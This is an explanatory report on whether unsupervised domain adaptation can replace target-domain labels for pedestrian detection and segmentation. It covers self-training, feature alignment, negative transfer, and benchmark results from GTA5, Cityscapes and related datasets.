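# Can Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Replace Labelled Data from the Place of Use?

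## What does unsupervised domain adaptation promise, and what are target labels for?

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is a family of machine-learning methods for making a model work in a setting where nobody has labelled the data with the correct answers. The model is trained on labelled data from one setting and unlabelled data from the new one. Researchers developed these methods because a model usually loses accuracy when the data in use differ from its training data, and because paying people to label data for every new setting is slow and expensive. Two of the main applications are driving and medical imaging, where a wrong output can injure someone, so it matters whether good results from adaptation can take the place of labels collected where the system will run.

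Suppose a company has a pedestrian detector, a program that finds people in images from a car's camera. The company trained it on images from a driving simulator and on images from city A in which staff had marked every pedestrian. It now wants to use the detector in city B, where its vehicles have recorded many hours of video but nobody has marked any pedestrians. The simulator and city A together form the source domain, and city B is the target domain. A label is the correct answer for one piece of data (here, where the pedestrians in an image are), and target labels are labels for data from city B. Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, use "unsupervised" for this combination of labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If the company also labelled some of the city B video and trained on it, Wilson and Cook would call this semi-supervised domain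 adaptation. The company could also use its existing detector in city B without adaptation. A model trained only on source data is called the source-only baseline, and adaptation is worthwhile only if it performs better than this baseline.

A detector that works in one city can fail in another because of differences in location, weather, lighting, textures, sensor properties and the mix of objects in the scene (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025, *VFM-UDA++*). A detector trained in a simulator can fail almost completely on real streets. In *UnrealEvent* (2026), a detector trained on simulated data scored 0.059 for pedestrians on real data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.356 after further training on 2,436 labelled real images. A controlled comparison in the same paper indicated that most of the improvement came from the real images and little from the simulated ones. This is a severe case, because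 the detector used event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of ordinary frames, and the simulated pedestrians varied little.

Moving a model from one place to another can also hurt its performance, and UDA promises to reduce that harm. In *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026), a detector trained in a simulated rural town did poorly in a simulated urban one, with an average precision of only 59.2% for cars. The researchers then trained it further on pseudo-labels from the urban town. A pseudo-label is a model's prediction on unlabelled data, used as if it were the correct answer. The prediction usually comes from the model being adapted, but in this experiment the predictions came from roadside sensors. All the scores rose, and the adapted detector reached 76.1% for cyclists, against 68.5% for one trained from scratch. The researchers could measure the improvement because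 a simulator provides the exact position of every car and cyclist.

### How researchers score a model

Perception research mostly deals with two tasks. In object detection, the model gives each object a category and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. Much of the work on UDA for driving uses segmentation, and its usual score is intersection over union (IoU). Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, give the formula for one class:

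IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigned to the class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels in the class that it missed. Suppose 1,000 pixels in a set of test images belong to pedestrians. The model marks 900 pixels as pedestrian and is right about 700 of them. Then TP is 700, FP is 200 and FN is 300, so the IoU is 700 / 1,200, or about 0.58. If the images contain 100,000 pixels in all, the model has correctly classified 99.5% of them as pedestrian or not pedestrian. That percentage is nearly useless because most of the pixels it counts are sky and road, which are easy to tell from a person and which IoU leaves out.

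Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average of the IoU over all classes. If the model above scores 0.95 on road and 0.90 on cars, its mIoU over the three classes is 0.81, well above its score on pedestrians. The Cityscapes benchmark averages over 19 classes, so a 19-point drop in the pedestrian score alone lowers the mIoU by only one point. Cordts and colleagues pointed out that, within each class, IoU gives more weight to objects that cover a large area of the image, and they proposed a second score that corrects for size. A person close to the car may fill thousands of pixels and a child far down the street only a few dozen, so a model can miss the child entirely with almost no effect on its IoU.

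Detection has its own score, average precision, which combines the share of predicted boxes that are right with the share of real objects that the detector found. In the common version called AP50, a box counts as right if its IoU with a labelled box is at least 0.5. All these scores depend on true positives, false positives and false negatives, which are counted by comparing predictions with labels. The company has no labels for city B, so it cannot compute any of these scores there.

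### What a label costs

Cityscapes is a collection of street images from 50 cities, most of them in Germany, and has become a standard target domain in UDA research. Cordts and colleagues had 5,000 of the images labelled in fine detail, which took more than 1.5 hours per image on average, including checking (over 7,500 hours in all). They also had 20,000 images labelled coarsely, in under seven minutes each, with less accurate object edges. They deliberately avoided recording in heavy rain or snow because they thought such weather needed its own datasets.

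Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, supplied one with 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow, which took an average of 3.3 hours each to label. The extra time was needed because even a person cannot make out some regions of a blurred or dark image. The annotators first drafted a labelling from the image alone and left doubtful pixels blank. They then filled in what they could using the surrounding video and a photograph of the same scene in clear daytime weather. To get those photographs, the team had to drive every route a second time and match the two recordings by GPS. So labelling takes the most work in the conditions where a detector trained in fair weather most needs checking.

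These labels are very good but not perfect. When two people independently labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

Synthetic images avoid the expense of manual labelling because the program that draws the scene can also write the labels. This cost difference still motivates the field. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) opens by contrasting costly pixel labels with cheap synthetic ones. Bounding boxes are quicker to draw than pixel outlines, but *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) still counts manual annotation among the main bottlenecks in producing training data for detectors.

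### Training, choosing and measuring

Suppose the company pays for labels in city B after all. It could use them in three ways, and much of the confusion about what UDA replaces comes from treating these uses as one.

The detector could train on target labels. The training program compares each prediction with its label and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Unsupervised domain adaptation offers a substitute for this training.

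A hospital could use target labels to choose among the many models that training produces. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) describes the usual routine, in which engineers save snapshots of the model (checkpoints) during training, score each on labelled validation images, keep the best, then start again with different settings. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested UDA on medical images with several algorithms, three strengths of adaptation and 50 checkpoints per run. That came to about 16,500 configurations over eleven pairs of source and target, or roughly 1,500 for each pair. A hospital can install only one model, and without target labels its staff cannot directly compare the models on the hospital's own images.

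It could also use the labels to measure the detector it has chosen. This requires a labelled target test set, made up of images from city B that were not used to train or choose the detector. The candidate that scores best out of 1,500 on a given set of images does so partly because it is good and partly by luck, and the luck will not carry over to the road. Cordts and colleagues, for example, split the finely labelled Cityscapes images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They withheld the test labels from the public and never divided a city between sets. Sakaridis and colleagues reserved 2,000 of their 4,006 images for testing.

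The "unsupervised" in UDA strictly rules out target labels for training and for choosing. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, built a benchmark on that reading: the target data carry no labels while a method learns and while its settings are under selection, and labels enter only at the end, to compute the accuracy of the final model. Many researchers have been less strict, and Musgrave and colleagues report that most UDA papers choose checkpoints by their score on target labels. The literature calls this oracle selection. (Confusingly, segmentation papers also use "oracle" for a model trained on target labels, which is a different thing.)

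Even when strict adaptation succeeds, it does not measure how well the adapted model performs. Suppose the company adapts two detectors to city B with slightly different settings, and one misses one pedestrian in a thousand while the other misses one in twenty. Both produce plausible boxes with confidence scores, and a missed pedestrian leaves no box to inspect. The company can't tell which detector is better unless someone knows where the pedestrians were.

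Pseudo-labels cannot fill this gap by themselves. A detector scored against its own predictions gets a perfect score even if it missed objects. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) note in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* that when the domain changes, pseudo-labels include objects that are not there and omit real objects that are harder to detect. High confidence is also weak evidence that a model is accurate. Musgrave and colleagues give the example of a model that confidently puts every image into the same class. Subtler statistics may do better, but researchers need labelled data to establish how much better.

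The company might reply that its method has an excellent record elsewhere. That record is real evidence, but it was obtained with target labels. As Englert and Dubbelman explain, UDA benchmarks always score the adapted model on the target domain's validation set, which has labels even though training never used them. Applying such a result to city B requires assuming that city B differs from the company's source data in much the same way as the benchmark's target differed from its source. Lalou and colleagues observe that in real applications the nature of the shift is often unknown. Labels from city B would directly test the assumption.

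### What each side claims

Several papers support the case for doing without target labels. *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes UDA as crucial for avoiding pixel-by-pixel annotation of each new setting. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, write that UDA could yield a model "practically as effective as a fully-supervised model", meaning one trained on many target labels. They base this claim on vision foundation models, which are large image models pre-trained on broad data and then fine-tuned for a task, and on benchmark scores within a few points of full supervision. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* cites two earlier studies in which pedestrian detectors adapted without target labels performed nearly as well as supervised ones.

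The economic argument for adaptation is that test vehicles collect unlabelled video simply by driving, whereas labelling takes hours per image and must be repeated for every new city, season and camera. Simulators can also produce rare and dangerous events that nobody could film on purpose. Englert and Dubbelman found images in which their adapted model's output looked more accurate than the official Cityscapes labels, so part of the remaining gap to full supervision may come from annotation errors. If the adapted model is already that close, labelling thousands of images in city B looks like a poor use of money.

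The opposing side argues that somebody needed target labels to find out how close the model was, and nobody has them for city B. When Sakaridis and colleagues adapted models from Cityscapes to ACDC, their set of bad-weather images, the methods of the time recovered at best a small part of what full supervision gained. Several left the model worse than the source-only baseline, which is known as negative transfer. Newer methods are far better, so the result is weak evidence of how often adaptation fails today. But it does show that a training procedure can run to completion and produce a worse model, and that labels were needed to detect this.

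Some UDA researchers make similar concessions. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021), which proposes a way to tune adapted models without labels, accepts that a small set of target labels may be reasonable for methods that are hard to tune this way. Englert and colleagues assume that a small amount of labelled data can be obtained for practically any driving domain, given the money at stake. They also doubt whether UDA's modest advantage over the source-only baseline justifies the added complexity, now that foundation models have made that baseline so strong.

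The two positions are partly compatible, since one can accept that training labels for city B would be wasteful and still want a labelled test set from there. They conflict when someone proposes to drop the test set as well, because the method has worked in enough other places. That would be a sensible bet for a photo-sorting app, but for a car, the company has to defend it to other people. In safety engineering, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system's makers designed it to work, including places, weather and times of day. Adding city B enlarges the car's ODD. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Once that use includes city B, the assurance case has to support the claim that the detector finds pedestrians well enough there. A score from city A supports this claim only as far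 as the company can show that the two cities are alike in the ways that affect the detector.

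## How do adaptation methods learn without target labels?

City B's video has no labels, so training on it requires some other signal. Self-training uses the model's own predictions in place of labels. Feature alignment trains the network to represent source and target images alike, and image translation redraws the source images to look like target images. Each approach depends on an assumption about how the two domains are related. For driving scenes, self-training has become the dominant approach. Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2021) chose it for *DAFormer* because adversarial training, a common form of feature alignment, was less stable and by then scored lower.

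### Self-training step by step

In the simplest version, which Englert and colleagues call naive UDA, the company trains a model on the simulator and city A, then freezes it and records its prediction for every pixel of the city B images. It then trains a new model on the source images with their true labels and the city B images with the recorded predictions as pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels stay fixed, so the new model learns the first model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

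Modern methods refresh the pseudo-labels throughout training. They keep two copies of the network: a student, which learns from the data, and a teacher, which supplies the pseudo-labels and slowly follows the student. Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *MIC*, describe a version whose main parts are still in use with foundation models. One training step runs as follows:

1. The student labels a few source images, and the program compares the result with the true labels.
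2. The teacher labels a few unaltered target images. The most probable class at each pixel becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The student labels altered copies of those target images, with changed colours, blur and regions mixed in from other images. The program compares the result with the pseudo-labels.
4. The student labels the target images again with most of each picture hidden, and the program makes the same comparison.
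5. The program adjusts the student to reduce the total loss, then moves the teacher slightly towards the student.

The total loss is

L = L_source + q × (λ₁ × L_target + λ₂ × L_masked)

The three L terms on the right come from steps 1, 3 and 4. Each is a cross-entropy. For every pixel, the program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the labelled class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the target terms count, and Hoyer and colleagues set both to 1.

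The factor q is the share of pixels in a target image for which the teacher's highest class probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.968. Early in training few pixels pass, so the target images have little influence. The same q applies to every pixel in the image, so in a scene that is mostly road and sky, the few dozen pixels of a distant child can get a high q even though the teacher was unsure about them.

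The teacher's update is an exponential moving average:

φ ← α × φ + (1 − α) × θ

Here φ are the teacher's parameters, θ are the student's and α is a smoothing factor. With α at 0.999, the teacher's parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the student's at each step. If the student's parameters stayed fixed, the teacher's would cover half the distance in about 700 of the 40,000 steps in a typical run. The teacher is therefore an average of the student over many past steps, so its pseudo-labels are steadier than the student's predictions at any one step.

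The masked term helps the student distinguish classes that look alike. A patch of sidewalk can have nearly the same texture as the road, and the target images have no labels to show which is which. Hoyer and colleagues divide each target image into squares 64 pixels wide and hide each square with a probability of 0.7. The student must label the whole image, including the hidden parts, and match the labels the teacher predicts from the complete image. To do this, it has to infer the hidden parts from their surroundings, such as a kerb. Englert and Dubbelman add another term that keeps the student's features close to those of the pre-trained foundation model, so that fine-tuning does not erase what the student learned in pre-training.

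Most earlier methods shrank their images because two networks and images from two domains take up a lot of memory. Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2023) point out in *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* that models working on shrunken images often miss distant traffic lights and the limbs of distant pedestrians. They combine a large low-resolution crop for context with a small high-resolution crop for detail.

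Self-training assumes that the teacher's confident predictions are mostly right. It can tolerate scattered mistakes because the student learns the pattern that most of the pseudo-labels share, but the student also learns any mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Suppose a city B image shows a cyclist, and the teacher gives the class "pedestrian" a probability of 0.55 and the class "rider" 0.45. The pseudo-label records only "pedestrian", so the student can lower its loss on those pixels only by raising the probability of that class, say to 0.7. The teacher's probability then rises too, and after enough steps it may reach 0.97. The pixels now pass the confidence threshold, so the mistake has raised q, the program's measure of how far to trust the image. L_source is the main counterweight, because riders in the source images are labelled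 correctly, but it rarely corrects this mistake if the source contains few riders.

In detection, the same process can teach a model to miss a person. The detection version of MIC keeps only the teacher's boxes with confidence above 0.8. A pedestrian the teacher detects with confidence 0.7 therefore gets no box, and a standard detector's loss treats regions without a box as background.

In the DAFormer paper, Hoyer and colleagues proposed that rare classes are affected most. Scores for classes rare in the source data varied widely between runs that differed only in the random order of the images. The bicycle score began to climb at a different point in each run, and it finished lower in runs where it began to climb later. They suggested that a network trained on bicycles late has already learned a strong bias towards common classes, which the teacher then confirms.

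To test the idea, they sampled source images with rare classes more often. Under their formula, a class that covers 0.1% of source pixels is sampled about 2.5 times as often as one that covers 1%, and about 20,000 times as often as one that covers 10%. (Road still appears constantly, because nearly every image contains some.) The mIoU rose from 58.2 to 64.0, with the largest gains for riders, trains, motorcycles and bicycles. But ordinary training also neglects rare classes, so this result alone does not show that pseudo-labels are at fault. In a second experiment, rare-class sampling together with a feature-distance term added 5.1 points without self-training and 8.0 points with it. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on self-training, but the extra 2.9 points fit the claim that pseudo-labels amplify the bias.

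Published scores for individual classes allow a rougher check. The table gives the IoU, in per cent, that Hoyer and colleagues report for five self-training methods that learned from images of the video game GTA and adapted to Cityscapes.

| Method | Road | Car | Person | Rider | Bicycle | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBST | 91.8 | 82.7 | 53.1 | 24.0 | 42.8 | 16.0 |
| DACS | 89.9 | 84.5 | 67.2 | 35.8 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
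| CorDA | 94.7 | 90.2 | 66.7 | 35.9 | 56.0 | 0.0 |
| ProDA | 87.8 | 88.8 | 70.7 | 39.2 | 56.4 | 1.0 |
| DAFormer | 95.7 | 92.3 | 72.2 | 44.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 |

Three of the methods almost completely failed to recognise trains while scoring close to 90 or better on road. CBST, which gives extra weight to rare classes, did better on trains than those three despite having the lowest average of the five. This pattern supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the networks differ and there is no source-only baseline, so the networks may have lost the ability to recognise trains before self-training had any effect. In their own runs, Hoyer and colleagues saw the network recognise trains early on and then stop, which they attributed to overfitting to the synthetic images.

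Common classes can also be difficult. When the source was Synthia, another synthetic dataset, DAFormer scored only 40.7 on sidewalk, against 61.6 for CorDA. Sidewalk resembles road, and the MIC paper lists that pair among the typical confusions, along with pedestrian and rider.

### Feature alignment

Before a network assigns a class to an image, its feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. Feature alignment trains the extractor until features from city B have the same distribution as features from the source. A classifier that works on source features should then work on city B as well.

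Adversarial training makes source and target features similar by using a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator is trained to tell from the features which domain an image came from. At the same time, the extractor is trained to make that impossible, while the classifier learns from the source labels. Other methods use no discriminator and directly minimise a statistical distance between the two sets of features, such as the difference in how features vary together.

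This approach assumes that matching features also matches classes, so that pedestrians in city B get features similar to those of pedestrians in the source data. The discriminator only distinguishes domains, so it cannot ensure this. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which each sample is a single number. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A rule that puts everything between −0.5 and 1.5 in class 1 is always right in both domains. Adding 1 to each source value and subtracting 1 from each target value aligns the domains exactly, since both then fill the range from 0 to 1. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target.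 Any classifier that is right about a value in one domain is therefore wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1.

This example shows a gap in the usual justification for alignment. By a well-known theorem, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, the distance between the domains, and the lowest combined error that any one classifier could achieve on both (plus an allowance for limited data). Alignment reduces the first two, but in this example it raises the third from 0 to 1, and the third cannot be computed without target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the related objection that the theory applies to a fixed representation and does not account for information that alignment throws away.

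In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) constructed two target domains with identical unlabelled data and opposite labels. Alignment produces the same model for both, so the model that is entirely right in one domain is entirely wrong in the other. Labels such as "pedestrian" and "lamp post" are not reversed between real cities, so such total failures are unlikely on the road. A difference in how often pedestrians appear is much more likely and is enough to cause errors.

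Suppose the company's samples are small crops from images. Half of the source crops show a pedestrian, but only a tenth of the city B crops do. Suppose also that alignment succeeds completely. The classifier then receives identically distributed features from both domains, so it labels the same share of crops as pedestrians in both. Call this share p. In the source the true share is 0.5, so the classifier must be wrong on at least |p − 0.5| of the crops. In city B it must be wrong on at least |p − 0.1|. Whatever p is,

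source error + target error ≥ |p − 0.5| + |p − 0.1| ≥ 0.4

Training rewards accuracy on the source labels, which pushes p towards 0.5. The classifier then marks 500 of 1,000 crops from city B as pedestrians when only 100 are, so at least 400 are false alarms. If instead a tenth of the source crops and half of the city B crops show a pedestrian, the classifier marks only 100 of the 1,000 and misses at least 400 people. A larger network or more unlabelled video would not prevent these errors.

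Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, a lower limit on the summed errors of every method that aligns features. The limit grows with the difference in class proportions and shrinks when the alignment is less complete. It is cautious (about 0.07 for the proportions above), but it also covers imperfect alignment, which is what real training produces. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that such algorithms are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

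### Image translation

In image translation, a generator network redraws each simulator frame in the style of city B's camera, and the detector trains on the redrawn frames with their original labels. The generator usually learns as part of a generative adversarial network. Wilson and Cook explain that in such a network, a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

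The labels remain correct only if redrawing does not change the content. A discriminator that judges whether a picture looks like city B does not guarantee this. If pedestrians are scarcer in city B than in the simulator, the generator can make its pictures more typical of the city by removing some pedestrians, whose labels would then mark empty pavement. Wilson and Cook also note that a generator can collapse into producing only a few kinds of image, which would give the detector less variety than the simulator offered.

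### Adapting without the source data or during use

Source-free adaptation starts from a trained model and unlabelled target data, without access to the source data. A hospital might buy a model from a company that cannot share the patient scans used to train it. If the hospital adapts the model by self-training, the loss no longer includes L_source, the only term that uses true labels.

Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use, typically by adjusting a small part of it. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested two common forms in *RLSbench*. One of them, BN-adapt, recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal values, from target data instead of source data. This assumes that the averages changed because the images look different. When a car leaves a crowded city centre for an empty motorway, the averages also change because the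 content is different, and the adjustment can distort features that worked well before.

The other form, TENT, adjusts the model to reduce the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. With two classes, an even split of probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 99 to 1 has 0.08 bits. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence has the same low entropy as a right one, so TENT depends on the same assumption as self-training. Both forms change the model while it is in use on the road, so it is no longer exactly the one that engineers tested before release.

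### How adaptation makes a model worse

The source-only baseline learns nothing about city B, but every term in its loss comes from a true label. Adaptation adds loss terms that reward agreement with a teacher model or similarity between domains. Greater agreement or similarity usually accompanies higher accuracy in the target domain, and negative transfer occurs when it doesn't.

Garg and colleagues examined one cause by training more than 30,000 models on 560 source-target pairs and varying the class proportions in the target. The pairs came from 14 datasets, including one of tumour images from different hospitals. Adaptation often beat the source-only baseline when the source and target had similar proportions. When the proportions differed severely, the popular methods often fell below the baseline, except for Noisy Student, a self-training method. The failures occurred in feature alignment,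 self-training and test-time adaptation. The experiments covered classification, and the researchers created the differences in proportions artificially, so the company cannot use the results to estimate how often a driving model would have this problem.

Garg and colleagues also found that two simple corrections recovered much of the loss. The first balances the classes during training, using pseudo-labels for the target data. The second rescales the classifier's outputs after training, using an estimate of the target proportions. If a classifier trained on balanced data gives a crop a 0.6 probability of showing a pedestrian, and pedestrians make up an estimated tenth of city B's crops, the corrected probability is 0.14. The corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class proportions differed greatly between domains, and changed little otherwise. The estimate is guaranteed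 to be reliable only if each class looks the same in both domains, and a new city or camera can easily change how a class looks. If pedestrians really made up three tenths of the crops, the corrected probability should have been 0.39, and the faulty estimate would make the detector report pedestrians too rarely.

Adaptation can also improve a model at first and then make it worse. Zhao and colleagues used adversarial training to adapt digit classifiers between three datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose rapidly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the source training data kept improving, so engineers who could see only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

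## How large are the gains on synthetic-to-real and cross-city benchmarks?

Adaptation can raise or lower a model's accuracy in the target domain, so its value depends on how often it beats the source-only baseline and by how much. Most of the evidence for driving scenes comes from a few public benchmarks.

### The standard tests

The most common test is GTA5 to Cityscapes. GTA5 has 24,966 images from a video game, with every pixel labelled in the 19 classes that Cityscapes uses. A method trains on these images and on the Cityscapes training images without their labels, and its score is the mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images. SYNTHIA to Cityscapes works the same way with 9,400 images of a virtual city, but SYNTHIA covers only 16 of the classes, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from GTA5.

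Cityscapes to ACDC uses real images for both source and target and changes only the conditions. Sim10k to Cityscapes tests object detection, with 10,000 video-game images as the source, "car" as the only class, and AP50 as the score. Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes also tests detection. Its target is the Cityscapes images with computer-generated fog added, so the source and target show the same streets.

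### Scores from GTA5 to Cityscapes since 2019

The ADVENT method reached an mIoU of 45.5 on this test in 2019. DACS reached 52.1 in 2021, followed by DAFormer at 68.3 and MIC at 75.9. In 2025 Englert and Dubbelman reported 79.8 for VFM-UDA++, which adapts DINOv2, a vision foundation model. The same network trained on the Cityscapes labels scored 85.0. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reported a lower score than VFM-UDA++ in 2026, 77.4, but with a network about a quarter of the size.

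Both adaptation methods and newer networks contributed to the rise. *Dual-Foundation Models* includes runs of several older methods on two networks, which allows a rough estimate of each contribution. On DeepLabV2, the older network, DACS scored 55.9 and MIC 63.5, so four generations of adaptation methods added 7.6 points. Moving MIC to the newer DAFormer network added another 11.7 points, about three fifths of the combined improvement.

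A better network also improves results without adaptation. Englert and Dubbelman's DINOv2 network, trained on GTA5 alone, scored 71.8 on Cityscapes, more than DAFormer scored with adaptation.

### The same network with and without adaptation

Englert and colleagues isolated the effect of adaptation by training networks of one design on the same labelled source data, with and without adaptation to unlabelled Cityscapes images. They repeated the comparison for several collections of source data. SynScapes and UrbanSyn are synthetic street scenes, BDD100K is American driving footage, and Mapillary Vistas is a large set of street-level photographs. The last column gives the share of the gap to full supervision (85.0) that adaptation closed.

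| Labelled source data | Source-only mIoU | Adapted mIoU | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 | 61% |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 | 54% |
| BDD100K | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 | 36% |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 | 34% |
| BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 | none |

The gain shrinks steadily as the baseline improves. This is partly because a model that already scores 83.0 has little room to improve, but adaptation also closes a smaller share of the remaining gap. Adding two more synthetic datasets raised the source-only score from 71.8 to 79.7, almost exactly the score adaptation reached from GTA5 alone. A company that can generate more varied simulator images can therefore get most of the benefit without video from city B.

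The fall from 83.0 to 82.7 is too small to count as harm. The comparison gives one score for each setting, and retraining the same model can easily change a score by a few tenths of a point. The result suggests that adaptation added nothing once the source data included varied real streets.

The simplest form of self-training, with fixed pseudo-labels, raised the score from GTA5 by only 1.8 points, to 73.6, and the score from three synthetic datasets by only 1.0, to 80.7. (The paper gives the first gain as 2.2, which does not match its scores.) The 8-point gain came from a particular, heavily engineered method, so a team that builds its own simpler version can expect a smaller gain.

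Englert and colleagues also checked whether adapting to Cityscapes made the models worse elsewhere. They scored each model on WildDash2, a varied set of driving scenes that none of the models had trained on. Adaptation improved every score, from 65.5 to 69.0 when the source was GTA5 and from 73.9 to 74.7 when it was the three real datasets. The models had evidently learned something about real streets in general, as well as the look of Cityscapes.

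### Which models and classes gain most

In *Rein++*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted six foundation models from GTA5 to Cityscapes. Adaptation helped all six, especially the weak models. CLIP, the weakest, rose from 62.4 to 72.0, while the largest DINOv2 model rose from 71.9 to 77.0.

Wei and colleagues' method uses the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects without naming them. When they removed the part that uses these outlines, the adapted score of the smaller DINOv2 model fell from 76.9 to 71.8, less than a point above the 70.9 it scored without adaptation. Removing one part without retuning the others may exaggerate its importance, but the result suggests that much of the gain came from the object outlines supplied by a second foundation model.

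The gains also differed greatly between classes. For the smaller DINOv2 model, adaptation raised the IoU for trains by 19.9 points, trucks by 17.6 and riders by 13.4. These three classes account for almost half of the rise in mIoU. The IoU for pedestrians rose by 2.7 points, from 81.1 to 83.8, compared with a 6-point rise in the average, and the IoU for poles fell slightly.

Results in bad weather show that comparing an adapted model with older methods can overstate the gain from adaptation. On the test from Cityscapes to ACDC, the best adapted model in *Rein++* scored 78.4, 8 points above MIC's 70.4, but an unadapted model from the same paper scored 77.6. *Rein++* does not say which foundation model produced the unadapted score. If it was one of the two DINOv2 models, adaptation added either 0.1 or 0.8 points. The unadapted model's weakest condition was night, where it scored 70.6, compared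 with 79.5 in snow.

Scores on Dark Zurich, a set of night-time images, rose by a similar amount, from 60.2 for MIC to 71.5 for the best adapted model in *Rein++*. Wei and colleagues report no unadapted score on this dataset, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from adaptation.

### Weak baselines in object detection

Some detection papers had reported that adaptation doubled the source-only score, or even beat a detector trained on target labels. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) found in *Align and Distill* that weak baselines had inflated these results. The adapted detectors were trained on images with random colour changes and erased patches, and many used a moving average of the model's parameters, like the teacher in self-training. Neither technique needs target data, but the source-only detectors were trained without them. Kay and colleagues argue that a baseline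 should receive every improvement that works without target data. On Foggy Cityscapes, this change alone raised the source-only AP50 by 7.2 points.

In its published results, Adaptive Teacher, a self-training method from 2022, raised AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes from 23.5 for a source-only detector to 50.9, while a detector trained on target labels reached 42.7. When Kay and colleagues rebuilt all three detectors with the same modern network and similar training, the source-only detector scored 51.9, Adaptive Teacher 61.0 and the detector trained on target labels 62.4. The gain from adaptation fell from 27.4 points to 9.1, and adaptation no longer beat target labels.

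The older methods fared worse on the test from Sim10k to Cityscapes. The table gives AP50 for networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled by category, and for networks further pre-trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects. ALDI++ is Kay and colleagues' own method.

| Detector | ImageNet pre-training | COCO pre-training |
|---|---|---|
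| Source-only | 61.4 | 76.8 |
| UMT | 41.8 | 58.7 |
| SADA | 55.7 | 71.8 |
| Probabilistic Teacher | 64.3 | 70.6 |
| MIC | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| ALDI++ | 69.1 | 78.2 |
| Trained on target labels | 83.3 | 86.1 |

With COCO pre-training, all five older methods made the detector 3.7 to 18.1 points worse. Only ALDI++ beat the baseline, by 1.4 points. With ImageNet pre-training, Probabilistic Teacher and MIC also beat the baseline, so the paper's claim that only ALDI++ does so depends on the pre-training.

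COCO includes labelled cars, which probably explains much of the difference. A "source-only" detector that starts from COCO has already learned from real cars before it trains on the video game, so it gains less from unlabelled images of real cars. The baseline benefited from labels on real photographs, though none came from Cityscapes.

When Kay and colleagues switched to a stronger network, a vision transformer, the source-only score on this test rose to 81.7 and ALDI++ reached 81.8. A detector trained on target labels scored 89.8, so adaptation closed only 0.1 points of the 8.1-point gap.

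The team that ran these comparisons also developed the winning method, and it used fixed settings for the rival methods. More careful tuning might have improved the older ones. Adaptation worked well on Foggy Cityscapes, where ALDI++ with COCO pre-training raised AP50 from 59.1 to 66.8, 0.4 below the detector trained with target labels. Even with the vision transformer, it gained 2.9 points there. But adding synthetic fog to images of familiar streets is a mild change compared with moving to a different city.

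### How much unlabelled data helps

The company has many hours of video from city B, but using all of it may add little to the gain from using a fraction. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) tested several adaptation methods on image classification with between 1% and 100% of the target images, averaging three runs for each amount. In most cases, a quarter of the images gave an accuracy within one percentage point of the full set, and in some a tenth was enough. Labelled source data mattered much more. Going from half of it to all of it raised target accuracy by up to 10 points.

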